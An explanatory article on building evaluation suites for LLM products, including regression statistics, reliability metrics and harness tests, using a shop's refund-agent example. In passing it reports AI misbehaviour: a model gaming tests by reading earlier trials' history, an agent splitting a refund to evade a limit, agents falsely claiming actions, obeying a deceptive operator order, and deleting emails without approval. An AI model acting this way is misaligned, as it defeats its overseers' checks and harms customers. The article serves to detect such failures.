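# Evaluation suites for LLM products: detecting rare failures, multi-turn drift and policy violations

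## What an evaluation suite for an LLM product has to catch

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM product uses such a model for a particular job, such as answering a shop's customers or repairing code. Developers change these products often. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports between 1.5 and 18 releases a week in five open-source coding products. Any change can cause a regression, meaning that the product gets worse at something it used to do acceptably. An evaluation suite is the full set of tests, graders and live measurements a team uses to judge a change.

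### The parts that can change

Besides the model, an LLM product has a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. It usually has tools, which are functions the model can call by writing a request in a fixed format. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates tools that fetch data from tools that act, for instance by updating a customer record or handing a ticket to a person. The product also has a harness, which *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines as the code that builds the context (the text the model receives at each step), carries out the model's actions and determines when to stop. Serving code runs the model on its hardware and shares that hardware among many users' requests. People call a product an agent when its model works through tools over many steps.

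Users who notice a decline tend to blame the model. To test that assumption, Ben Sghaier and colleagues held the model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on the same 50 bug-fixing tasks, twice each. The share of bugs fixed ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant upward trend. Part of that spread is surely chance. About one pair of runs in eight disagreed on whether the same release had fixed the same bug, and at that rate, the results for 35 copies of a single release would probably span about ten percentage points. Changes in token use are harder to attribute to chance. Between two releases a day apart, the fix rate stayed at 26% while the tokens used per task rose by 52%. The researchers traced the rise to two code changes that had both passed all the project's unit and integration tests.

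Wang and colleagues ran five models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. The harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores, and no harness was best for every model. A team that switches to a new model therefore learns little from that model's scores in somebody else's harness.

Small edits can make an LLM product worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's coding product to a changed default setting, a bug in context handling and a system-prompt line that capped the length of replies. Changes to the serving set-up can also affect output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports significant differences in responses after changes to the number or version of the processors. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that a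 provider can also put a new version of a model behind the old name without the team's knowledge.

### Why one input gives different outputs

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the product usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. In a toy example from *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a support agent handling a refund dispute looks up the order 64% of the time, escalates the case 20%, asks a clarifying question 14% and denies the request 2%. If fifty customers sent the same message, about one of them would be denied on average.

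The difference then grows because the agent's first action becomes part of the context for its next step. A run that began with a denial, for example, lacks the order record that a lookup would have provided. Runs also vary because databases change and tools time out. Teams can turn off the random draw by setting the temperature parameter to zero, but some variation remains because the load on the server alters the arithmetic, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows.

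In ordinary software, a test that passed yesterday and fails today normally means that somebody broke something. In an LLM product, it may fail only because the model's output varies from run to run. *CASPER* (2026), a study of regression testing for LLM systems, takes up a proposal by Ma and colleagues to look for regressions in slices, which are groups of similar cases. The result of a single case varies too much to judge by, and an average over the whole suite can hide a regression in one slice.

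### A shop's support agent

Consider an online shop whose support agent can verify a customer's identity, look up orders, issue refunds and pass a conversation to a member of staff. The shop gives it four rules:

- Verify the customer's identity before discussing an order.
- Refund up to $100 without asking anyone.
- Pass any larger refund to a person.
- Give no refund more than 30 days after delivery.

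Real test policies are similar but longer. The retail policy in *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity by email address, or by name and zip code, even when the customer has already given a user ID. The agent must also get an explicit "yes" from the customer before changing anything in the database.

Suppose the shop's payment service times out on one refund in a hundred, and after one in fifty of those timeouts the agent sends the refund again without checking whether the original went through. The shop then pays one refund in 5,000 twice, or about two a month if it makes 10,000 refunds a month. A suite with 200 refund cases, each run once, has roughly a 4% chance of showing the fault, and no chance if its simulated payment service never times out.

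Multi-turn drift is a change in the product's behaviour, or in its record of the facts, as a conversation gets longer. Suppose a verified customer asks to return a $90 coat, and the agent looks up the order and correctly refuses because the coat arrived 41 days ago. The conversation moves on to other topics. To save space, the harness replaces the early messages with a summary that includes the coat and its price but omits the delivery date. Twenty messages later the customer asks again, and the agent gives the refund. A suite made of one-message tests would miss this failure, because the agent would correctly refuse the same request in an opening message.

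Suppose a verified customer wants $240 back for a faulty camera delivered 12 days ago. Under the policy, the agent must pass that request to a person, but it issues three refunds of $80 instead. Each call to the refund tool is within the $100 limit, so a code check that looks at one call at a time misses the policy violation.

An agent can also breach a policy just by what it says. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer demands a refund far above what the agent may offer. The agent fails if it promises the money or falsely claims to have sent the request to the finance department. In another task, the operator orders the agent never to admit that a refund was denied and to say that Finance has the request, so an agent that obeys deceives the customer. Refusing a refund that the policy allows is also a breach, such as when the support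 agent turns down a verified customer who wants $60 back on day ten. A team that tests only for forbidden refunds will miss this.

None of these failures would change an average score much. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that a mean success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails equally often but at random, or a formatting slip from a deleted file. They measure constraint violations separately and exclude that measure from their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the catastrophic harm an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves safely the other 99%.

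### The parts of a test

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines terms that suit the shop well. A test case is one defined input or scenario with a criterion for passing. For example, a verified customer asks for $60 back on a kettle that arrived ten days ago, and the agent passes if the database then holds exactly one refund of $60. One run of the case is a trial, and because outputs vary, a team runs several. Each trial should start from a clean copy of the environment. In some of its own tests, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials.

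Each trial has a transcript and an outcome to examine. The transcript is the full record of messages, tool calls and results, and the outcome is the state of the world afterwards. The two may not match. For example, an agent may write "your refund is on its way" when the database contains no refund.

A grader decides whether a case passes or fails. It can be code, a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model that follows a written rubric. One case can have several graders. In Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent, code checks that the database shows a processed refund and a closed ticket, and that the agent called the identity check and refunded no more than $100. An LLM judge scores whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. Graders work only if the criterion is clear, and Anthropic's standard is that two experts in the field would independently reach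 the same verdict.

The company also advises teams to grade what the agent produced more than the steps it took, because agents often find valid approaches that a test's author did not foresee. This is sound advice for code repair but not sufficient for the shop, where some of the rules are about the steps. An agent that reads out a customer's order before verifying their identity leaves the database in the same state as one that verifies first, so the violation is visible only in the transcript.

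### Testing for new abilities and testing for regressions

Suppose the shop wants its agent to start handling exchanges, and the agent correctly completes three of ten trial exchanges. Those ten cases are capability tests, which Anthropic recommends starting at a low pass rate so that there is room to improve. Regression tests cover what the agent already does, and their pass rate should be close to 100%, so a drop is a sign that something broke. Once the agent handles exchanges reliably, the exchange cases can move into the regression set.

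Ranking agents and catching regressions call for different cases. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, looked for the cases that best rank competing agents and chose those that between 30% and 70% of past attempts had passed. These cases are more informative because, under a standard model of test results, one trial provides information about an agent's ability in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's probability of passing. That quantity is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.01 when *p* is 99%. Keeping only these cases removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and left the rankings largely intact. The same filter would remove nearly every case from a healthy regression set, because those cases almost always pass and provide little information until something breaks.

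So a team should not add the two results together. If a new model passes eight more exchange cases but fails four refund cases that used to pass, the total rises by four even though some customers can no longer get refunds they could get before.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running the regression set automatically after any change to the model version, the prompt templates, the ranking of retrieved documents or most of the documents. The results are compared with earlier ones to find broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, but the wording doesn't have to be identical.

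### The layers of a suite

Teams combine several methods because the cheap ones miss a lot and the thorough ones are too slow to run on every edit. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) argues that ordinary unit and integration tests still apply to all the code outside the model, and these cost almost nothing to run. Simulated conversations, in which a second LLM plays the customer, cost more. Ndzomga gives a median of $22 for one run through 50 airline-support conversations, or 44 cents each, with a range from one cent to $3.61 depending on the model and the harness. Writing the scenarios costs extra. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) reports spending about $2.50 per scenario to have models generate and check new ones.

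Replay means giving a new version of the product the opening of a real past conversation and examining its next reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes infrastructure that has to be built only once, after which wider coverage mostly requires more computing. Even at OpenAI's scale, the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

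| Layer | What it examines in the shop's agent | Main cost | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component tests | Date arithmetic, the $100 limit, the format of tool calls | Engineers' time; almost nothing per run | Every code change |
| Graded cases | The quality of replies to single requests | Model calls, and people to check the LLM judge | During development |
| Regression set | Cases the agent already passes | Several trials of every case | Every change to model, prompt, tools or harness |
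| Simulated conversations | Policy compliance over many turns | About $0.44 per conversation (Ndzomga's median), plus the writing of scenarios | Before a release |
| Replay | The next reply in past real conversations | Infrastructure once, then computing | Before a new model goes live |
| Live measurement | What happens to actual customers | Customers meet the failures; an experiment takes days or weeks (Anthropic) | During and after release |

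Anthropic compares such a stack to slices of Swiss cheese, where each layer has holes in different places, so one layer stops what another lets through. This works only if the layers miss different failures. If the same LLM judge grades the regression set, the simulated conversations and the replayed traffic, and it does not flag three refunds of $80, the camera customer's case passes all three layers.

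## How many test cases it takes to see a regression

Suppose the shop's agent passes 90 of 100 test cases before an edit to its system prompt and 87 afterwards. The edit may have made the agent worse, or the drop may be due to chance, since the agent's replies vary from run to run and a different 100 cases might have been a little easier or harder. To tell which, a team has to know how large a drop chance alone can produce on 100 cases.

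### The error in a pass rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the framework that most later work on LLM tests builds on or argues with. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the cases in a suite as a random draw from a much larger population of cases that the team could have written. The pass rate on the suite is then an estimate of the pass rate on that population. The standard error is the typical size of the gap between the two. For *n* independent cases, each run once, with a pass rate of *p*, it is

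√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

With 90 passes in 100 cases, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 84% to 96%. If the team drew many suites and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true pass rate. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.

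The factor of 1.96 comes from the normal approximation, which assumes that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested that assumption on simulated suites of 3 to 100 cases with known true pass rates. Even at 100 cases, the intervals labelled 95% contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

That shortfall is an average over agents of every ability, and the formula does much worse near 100%, where the pass rate on a regression set should be. If the agent passes every case, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. An agent with a true pass rate of 99% will pass all 100 cases 37% of the time, and each time the formula will wrongly put its pass rate at exactly 100%.

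Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which common statistics libraries include, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all pass rates as equally likely. For 20 passes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For 97 out of 100, it runs from 91.5% to 99.0%, while the normal formula gives 93.7% to an impossible 100.3%.

### More trials or more cases

A team that wants a more precise result can write more cases or run each existing case more times. These are not equivalent. Miller splits the variance (the square of the standard error) into two parts:

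(variance between cases + variance within cases / *K*) / *n*

Here *K* is the number of trials per case. The variance between cases arises because some cases are harder than others, and the variance within cases arises because the agent doesn't always do the same thing on the same case. Running more trials per case reduces only the variance within cases.

An agent could average a 90% pass rate on two suites of 100 cases in different ways. On suite A, it always passes half the cases and passes each of the others 80% of the time. On suite B, it always passes 90 cases and always fails the other ten. With one trial per case, both suites have a standard error of 3 points. With ten trials per case, suite A's standard error falls to 1.3 points, but suite B's stays at 3 because each case gives the same result every time.

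The variance between cases matters only if the team wants to make a claim about requests beyond its test set. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that enough trials can measure the pass rate on a fixed set of cases to any precision, while the pass rate on the wider population stays uncertain. NIST, the US standards agency, calls these two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. More trials will show the shop whether its agent still handles the kettle refund and 99 other listed requests, but it also needs more cases to find out whether customers in general will get worse service.

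The team should average the repeated trials of each case and analyse those averages. Ten trials of one case are not ten independent cases, so pooling them makes the result look more precise than it is. Indeed's *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026) avoids this problem by running each input several times and keeping its trials together when bootstrapping, which means recomputing the score on many artificial suites drawn at random from the real one. However, Bowyer and colleagues found bootstrap intervals too narrow on small suites, and a bootstrap can't help when no trial failed.

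Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a substitute for running extra trials to reduce the variation within cases. It changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between cases, which extra trials of the same cases can't reduce. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions correctly with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, it gets a question right only if that probability is above 50%. This removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them.

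### Passing every time

Teams measure whether an agent can repeat a success with pass^k, the probability that all *k* trials of a case succeed. Milletarì and Kundu credit this metric to Yao and colleagues. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% chance of passing each trial has a 42% chance (0.75³) of passing three in a row.

Raising the pass rate to the power *k* works for a single case. It works for a whole suite's average only if every case has the same pass rate. Suppose the agent always passes half the cases and passes each of the others 50% of the time. The average pass rate is 75%, but pass^3 is 100% on the first half and 12.5% on the second, which averages to 56%. The team has to raise each case's pass rate to the power *k* before averaging.

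An agent's average pass rate can be much higher than its pass^20, the share of tasks it passes in all 20 trials. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. GPT-5.2 had an average pass rate of 46% but a pass^20 of 12%. GPT-6 Astra had an average pass rate of 58%. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed all 20 trials on about one task in 50,000. Its reported pass^20 is 47%, because it passes many tasks almost every time and seldom passes the rest. It ranked fifth by average pass rate but second by pass^20.

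Even the 12% is slightly too high. GPT-5.2 passed all 20 trials on 44 of the 507 tasks, which is 8.7%. The higher figure comes from raising each task's observed pass rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 passes still contributes 0.95²⁰, or 36%. For a case with *c* passes in *n* trials, the unbiased estimate of the chance that *k* trials all pass is the number of ways to pick *k* of the passes, divided by the number of ways to pick any *k* trials. For eight passes in ten trials and *k* = 3, that is 56/120, or 47%, whereas cubing 80% gives 51%.

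A change can lower pass^k and leave the average unchanged. If the shop's old agent always passed three quarters of the cases and always failed the rest, its average and its pass^3 would both be 75%. A new version like the one above, which always passes half the cases and passes each of the others half the time, has the same average but a pass^3 of 56%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) looks for such changes by comparing settings task by task, based on whether the agent solves the task on every run.

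### Cases that share a source

Rewording existing cases is a quick way to enlarge a suite, but the new cases are not independent. If an agent splits a $240 refund into three in one version of the camera request, it will probably do the same in the other nine. Statisticians call such a group of cases a cluster. Miller uses a formula from the social sciences that increases the standard error according to how closely results within a cluster agree. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the formula tripled the standard error.

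Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with school maths problems generated from templates. When each of 100 problems came from a different template, the score typically varied by 2.7 points between draws of problems. When the 100 problems were ten variants each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% interval, which ignores clusters, contained the true score only about half the time.

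To plan for this, a team can multiply the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same cluster. For Qiu's templates, *ρ* was about 0.74, so ten variants per template multiply the variance by 7.7. If results for the shop's rewordings were as correlated, a suite of 600 cases made from 60 scenarios would give a pass rate only as precise as one from 78 independent cases.

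The correlation may be far smaller. Qiu found a typical value of about 0.04 among bug-fixing tasks from the same code repository, and 40 tasks from two repositories still gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. So the shop would have to measure *ρ* on its own earlier results. *ρ* is hard to estimate from the current suite if it has only a few clusters, and Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors are also too small on small suites.

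### Comparing two versions

To compare versions, the team needs the standard error of the difference between them. If it runs the old version on one set of 100 cases and the new version on another, the two variances add, and the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 100), or 4.5 points. The observed 3-point drop is smaller than one standard error.

By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. At this 5% significance level, 5% of changes with no real effect cause a false alarm. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a regression of a given size if it exists. With 100 cases per version, the power to detect a true fall from 90% to 87% is about 10%, so the team would miss about nine in ten such regressions.

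The usual target for power is 80%. The number of cases needed per version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / *d*²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates, *d* is the difference between them, 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms and 0.84 sets the power. For a fall from 90% to 87%, this is 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.03², or about 1,770 cases per version.

The team needs far fewer cases if it runs both versions on the same cases and compares the results case by case. A hard case is hard for both versions, so its difficulty largely cancels out, and only the cases whose result changed contribute to the measured difference. Suppose 5% of all cases passed on the old version but fail on the new one, and 2% failed on the old version but pass on the new one, for a net drop of 3 percentage points. The variance per case is 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03² = 0.0691, and the number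 of cases needed is 7.85 × 0.0691 / 0.03², or about 600.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared paired and unpaired tests on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The unpaired test typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Two versions of one product usually agree more often than two different models do, so the shop may see a larger reduction. Kotawala also found that several standard calculators give a figure for unpaired samples, and users who adjust it for pairing in the obvious way get half the right answer. In Kotawala's worked example, they would run 515 cases when they needed 1,028.

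McNemar's test (1947), which is simple enough to do by hand, ignores the cases on which the two versions agree and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than fair coin tosses plausibly would. Suppose the shop's score fell from 90 to 87 because the new version failed five cases that the old one passed and passed two that the old one failed. Seven tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 45% of the time, so the drop is little evidence of a regression. With the same proportions on 600 cases, the new version would lose 30 and gain 12, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

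| Cases | Chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 87%, different cases for each version | Same, with both versions on the same cases | 95% interval around a measured difference of zero (7% of cases change result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 21% | ±5.2 points |
| 300 | 21% | 51% | ±3.0 points |
| 600 | 37% | 80% | ±2.1 points |
| 1,770 | 80% | over 99% | ±1.2 points |

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) used a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which checks only for drops. Because the full 5% false-alarm rate applies to drops, this version would need about 475 cases instead of the 600. They tried it on models whose operators had changed the serving set-up or compressed the model to save money. Running the same model again changed the result on 1.3% of cases. On about 20,000 cases, the test narrowly flagged a drop of 0.3 points;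 a harmless change would produce a drop that large about 2.5% of the time.

The shop may see far more than 7% of its cases change result. In the study of Qwen Code by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, about one in eight pairs of runs disagreed even though the product hadn't changed. If 12.5% of paired results changed, the shop would need about 1,080 cases to detect the same 3-point fall. Running each case several times helps, because much of that disagreement is variation between runs of the same case. In an example of Miller's with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Collecting more answers would not bring it below about 6.6.

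Because unchanged cases contribute nothing to the test, Kübler and colleagues suggest deleting those that are unlikely to change. They ran a model ten times on a 12,000-question benchmark with some added randomness, then dropped the questions whose results never varied, nearly half of the total. The remaining questions still included 86% of the changes that one form of compression caused. Compression mostly changes answers that were borderline, but a new line in a system prompt can break a case that has passed a hundred times, so the shop has more reason to keep its steady cases.

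### Why small suites stall releases

Suppose now that the edit to the shop's prompt is harmless. The result changes on 7% of the cases, with as many going from pass to fail as from fail to pass. On 100 cases, the 95% interval for the measured difference is about ±5 points. Even if both versions score 90%, the team can't rule out that the new one is 5 points worse. The team may then hold back a harmless change out of caution, or ship it in a hurry because the test found "no significant difference". Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, objects to treating that result as evidence that the versions are equally good, because on a small enough suite no difference is detectable.

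A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The team sets a margin, the largest drop it is willing to accept, and clears the change only if the data rule out a larger drop. To check this, it computes the 95% interval for the difference and confirms that the largest drop in the interval is smaller than the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) requires the team to base the margin on the smallest difference that matters in practice and to set it before anyone looks at the results.

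With a margin of 3 points and a measured difference of zero, the shop can approve its edit on 600 cases, because the interval extends only to a drop of 2.1 points. On 100 cases it extends to a drop of 5.2 points, so the new version would have to score at least three cases better than the old one to pass. A harmless change does that roughly one time in five. On 600 cases, a harmless change passes about four times in five and otherwise needs more data.

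The number of cases grows with the inverse square of the margin, so going from 3 points to 1 raises the requirement from about 600 cases to about 5,500. Singh collected 1,707 public comparisons between language models and compressed copies of them, and in the median comparison 12% of the results had changed. At that rate, a 2-point margin takes 1,855 cases. That is enough to rule out a 2-point drop with 80% power, at a looser 5% one-sided level. Singh presents it as enough to show with the same power that two models differ by less than 2 points in either direction, but two equally good models would pass that two-sided test only about 60% of the time.

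Few published claims of equivalence state a margin in advance. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found none that did. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) set a margin of 3 points for a test on 542 programming tasks, and compressed models at two of the four sizes narrowly missed it. Those models may still be good, since 542 tasks is only just enough for such a test.

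The regression test in *AgentAssay* (2026) returns "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive", and a change can't pass if the test had too little power. This is better than treating every non-significant result as a pass, but it is less strict than a non-inferiority test. With 1,770 cases per version and a measured drop of 1.6 points, *AgentAssay*'s rule would pass the change because the drop is not significant and the power is high, even though the 95% interval would include drops of up to about 3.6 points.

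Teams can also make mistakes by shipping whichever version scores higher. *TAME* (2026) studied automated loops that propose edits to a prompt and keep the good ones. The loops started from a strong prompt and judged each edit on a small sample. When the loop accepted any apparent improvement, 45% of the accepted edits brought no gain on a separate test. In seven of ten runs, the prompt in use at some point fell more than 2 points below an earlier one. Requiring the improvement to exceed one standard error prevented these drops, and the loop achieved about the same overall gain with a third as many edits.

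### When 20 to 50 cases are enough

A new team can start testing before it has 600 cases. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. If an edit breaks a quarter of the cases and repairs none, a paired test on 30 cases has about 80% power to detect it. Six broken cases are enough for significance at the 5% level, because if breaks and repairs were equally likely, six changed cases would all go the same way only about 3% of the time.

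A small suite stops being useful once the regressions you need to detect are small. A two-sided McNemar test can't reach the 5% level with fewer than six changed results, even if every change is for the worse, and on 30 cases, six new failures are a drop of 20 points. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect the limits of their authority, has 45 paired scenarios and reports the smallest effect it can detect with them, which shows that it suits only large effects. A mature product rarely gets 20 points worse overnight, so its developers are looking for drops of 2 or 3 points. Anthropic also says that mature agents may need larger suites.

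A single failure can be worth investigating, whatever the size of the suite. If the agent refunds the $90 coat after 41 days, we know without a significance test that it broke the rule. The test is for deciding whether the new version breaks the rule more often than the old one.

### Failures too rare for the suite

For severe failures, the team may want to show that the failure rate is below some limit. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of approximately 3/*n* on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests. One well-known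 set of harmful requests has 520 prompts, so a perfect score on it shows only that the failure rate on such prompts is below about 0.6%.

A good agent can fail this test too. An agent that fails once in 10,000 trials has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000. The trials also have to be independent, so 3,000 rewordings of 50 requests don't count as 3,000 trials.

Comparing two rare rates is harder still. To detect a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% with 80% power, the formula for separate samples gives 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001², or about 23,500 trials per version. In that many trials, the old version would fail about 24 times and the new one about 47. At Ndzomga's median of 44 cents per simulated conversation, the two runs would cost about $21,000. Pairing saves few trials if failures occur at random, because the two versions will seldom fail on the same case. The grader would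 also have to be almost perfect, since one that wrongly fails 1% of good trials would report about eleven times the old version's true number of failures.

Kaur's solution is to make each trial more informative by choosing conditions under which a faulty system would fail often and a sound one would not. The shop's double refund happens once in 5,000 refunds, so ruling out that rate with ordinary refunds would take about 15,000 clean trials. But it happens only after the payment service times out, which happens in one of every 100 refunds. If the team makes the simulated service time out on every trial, 150 clean trials are enough to put the rate below one in 50 timeouts, which is the same as one in 5,000 refunds.

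## Component tests checked by code

The shop can cut the 150 timeout trials to one by having the harness prevent double refunds. If the payment service times out, the harness blocks a second refund for the same item until it has checked whether the first went through. To test this, code simulates one timeout, sends the refund call twice and checks that the database holds a single refund. The test involves no model, so it gives the same result every time and one run is enough.

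Teams would benefit from many more tests like this. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied ten widely used open-source agents, mainly the harness code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call and decides what to run. On average, the projects' own tests ran only 44% of those lines, with a range from 5% in RD-Agent to 93% in Kimi Code. When the researchers planted small faults in those lines, the tests caught 34% of them. The researchers then built a test generator for this kind of code. It found 122 bugs in the agents' latest versions, 88 of them new.

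### What code can check without reading prose

A team can test the harness by replacing the model with a mock, which returns scripted replies. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) combines mocks with recorded runs and automatic assertions, though it evaluates the benefits only qualitatively. For the shop, the mock might call a tool that doesn't exist, leave out the order number or give the amount as "eighty". In each case the harness should return an error to the model and pay nothing.

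The same format checks work on the real model's output, and code can also check where a tool call's arguments came from. Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk in *trajectory-judge* and planted one fault at a time in correct runs. One of the desk's rules requires every order number, product code and email address in a tool call to match something in the request or in an earlier tool result. This rule flagged all 50 runs in which the agent looked up the policy for an invented product.

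If the policy is too long to fit in every request, the harness searches it and inserts the relevant clauses. A retrieval test pairs each of a set of customer questions with the clause that answers it, and checks that the search returns that clause. For example, "The zip on my coat broke after six weeks" should return the 30-day rule. If the agent later gets such a question wrong, the team will know whether the search gave it the right rule.

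Code outside the model should enforce permission limits. Mohammadi's refund tool, like a real payment service, will pay out on an order whose eligibility nobody checked, so the shop needs its own guard between the model and the payments. The guard should accept refunds of $100 but not $100.01, and on day 30 but not day 31. It also has to add up what the shop has already refunded on the order to stop the camera customer's three refunds of $80, and a test should confirm that it refuses the second. Such tests are less common than they should be. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found mostly conventional regression tests in agent projects, and much less systematic testing of whether an agent can overstep its limits.

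### Tests of the context builder

The context builder is the part of the harness that assembles each request to the model. When a conversation gets too long, the builder drops early messages or replaces them with a summary, which developers call compaction. In the coat example, the summary left out the delivery date. Before any model receives the request, code can check whether it includes the date.

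Task scores may not show this kind of loss. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that forcing compaction barely changed the benchmark scores of models with very long contexts. But in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent that deleted ten emails without approval after the summary dropped a condition the user had set.

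According to *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a test should check that each applicable rule is present in the request, still forbids everything the original forbade, and still refers to the right person or object. The shop can write assertions to that standard. In the three below, a mock records the request the harness would have sent, so no model generates any text.

```
# After turn 30
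request = next_request(conversation(turns=30))
assert request.system_prompt == SHOP_POLICY

# After an idle hour
chat = conversation(verified_customer="C-1042")
clock.advance(minutes=60)
assert "Verified customer: C-1042" in next_request(chat).text

# After summarisation, with a summariser that returns nothing
chat = conversation(refused_refund="order 77")
summarise(chat, summariser=empty_summary)
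assert "Order 77 (coat): delivered 3 March, refund refused" in next_request(chat).text
```

The turn-30 assertion requires the exact text of the policy, so it fails if the policy is missing or has been replaced by a looser paraphrase. An exact match is fair here because code puts this text into the request.

The test includes the idle-hour assertion because harnesses often expire or clear stored data after a pause. If the shop wants customers to verify themselves again after an hour, the test should instead assert that the request marks the customer as unverified. Context-handling mistakes do reach users, including the Claude Code bug that dropped the model's earlier reasoning.

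The summarisation test deliberately uses an empty summary, so a harness passes only if it keeps its own record of decisions and copies them into every request. The order number ties the refusal to the coat, so the harness can't attach the refusal to the camera by mistake. A team whose harness relies on the summary alone would have to generate many summaries and count how many include the delivery date, because model-written summaries vary.

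Santos-Grueiro tested several ways of building the context in five simulated set-ups. All of them kept the policy when everything fitted in the context. Cutting off or summarising old messages failed to keep it in seven of ten cases under moderate overflow, and in all ten under severe overflow. Copying the policy word for word into each request always preserved it. However, the real agent conversations in the study did not overflow on their own, and a separate test of 90 trials produced no unsafe actions, so a missing policy does not by itself show that an agent will misbehave. The shop's agent, for example, might look up the delivery date again and refuse correctly. Even so, the assertion takes almost no compute to run, and a failure shows directly which code needs fixing.

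### Why exact matches fail at temperature zero

The model's replies can't be tested in the same way, by comparing each one with a stored reply, because they can vary even when the temperature is set to zero. Thinking Machines reported in September 2025 that one of Alibaba's Qwen models gave 80 different replies when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The most common reply appeared 78 times, so a test that expected it would have failed on 922 of the 1,000 runs.

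All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the team can't see or control. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply builds on that choice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially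 severe in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a similar option in SGLang, an open-source serving program. That option can also make replies repeatable above temperature zero.

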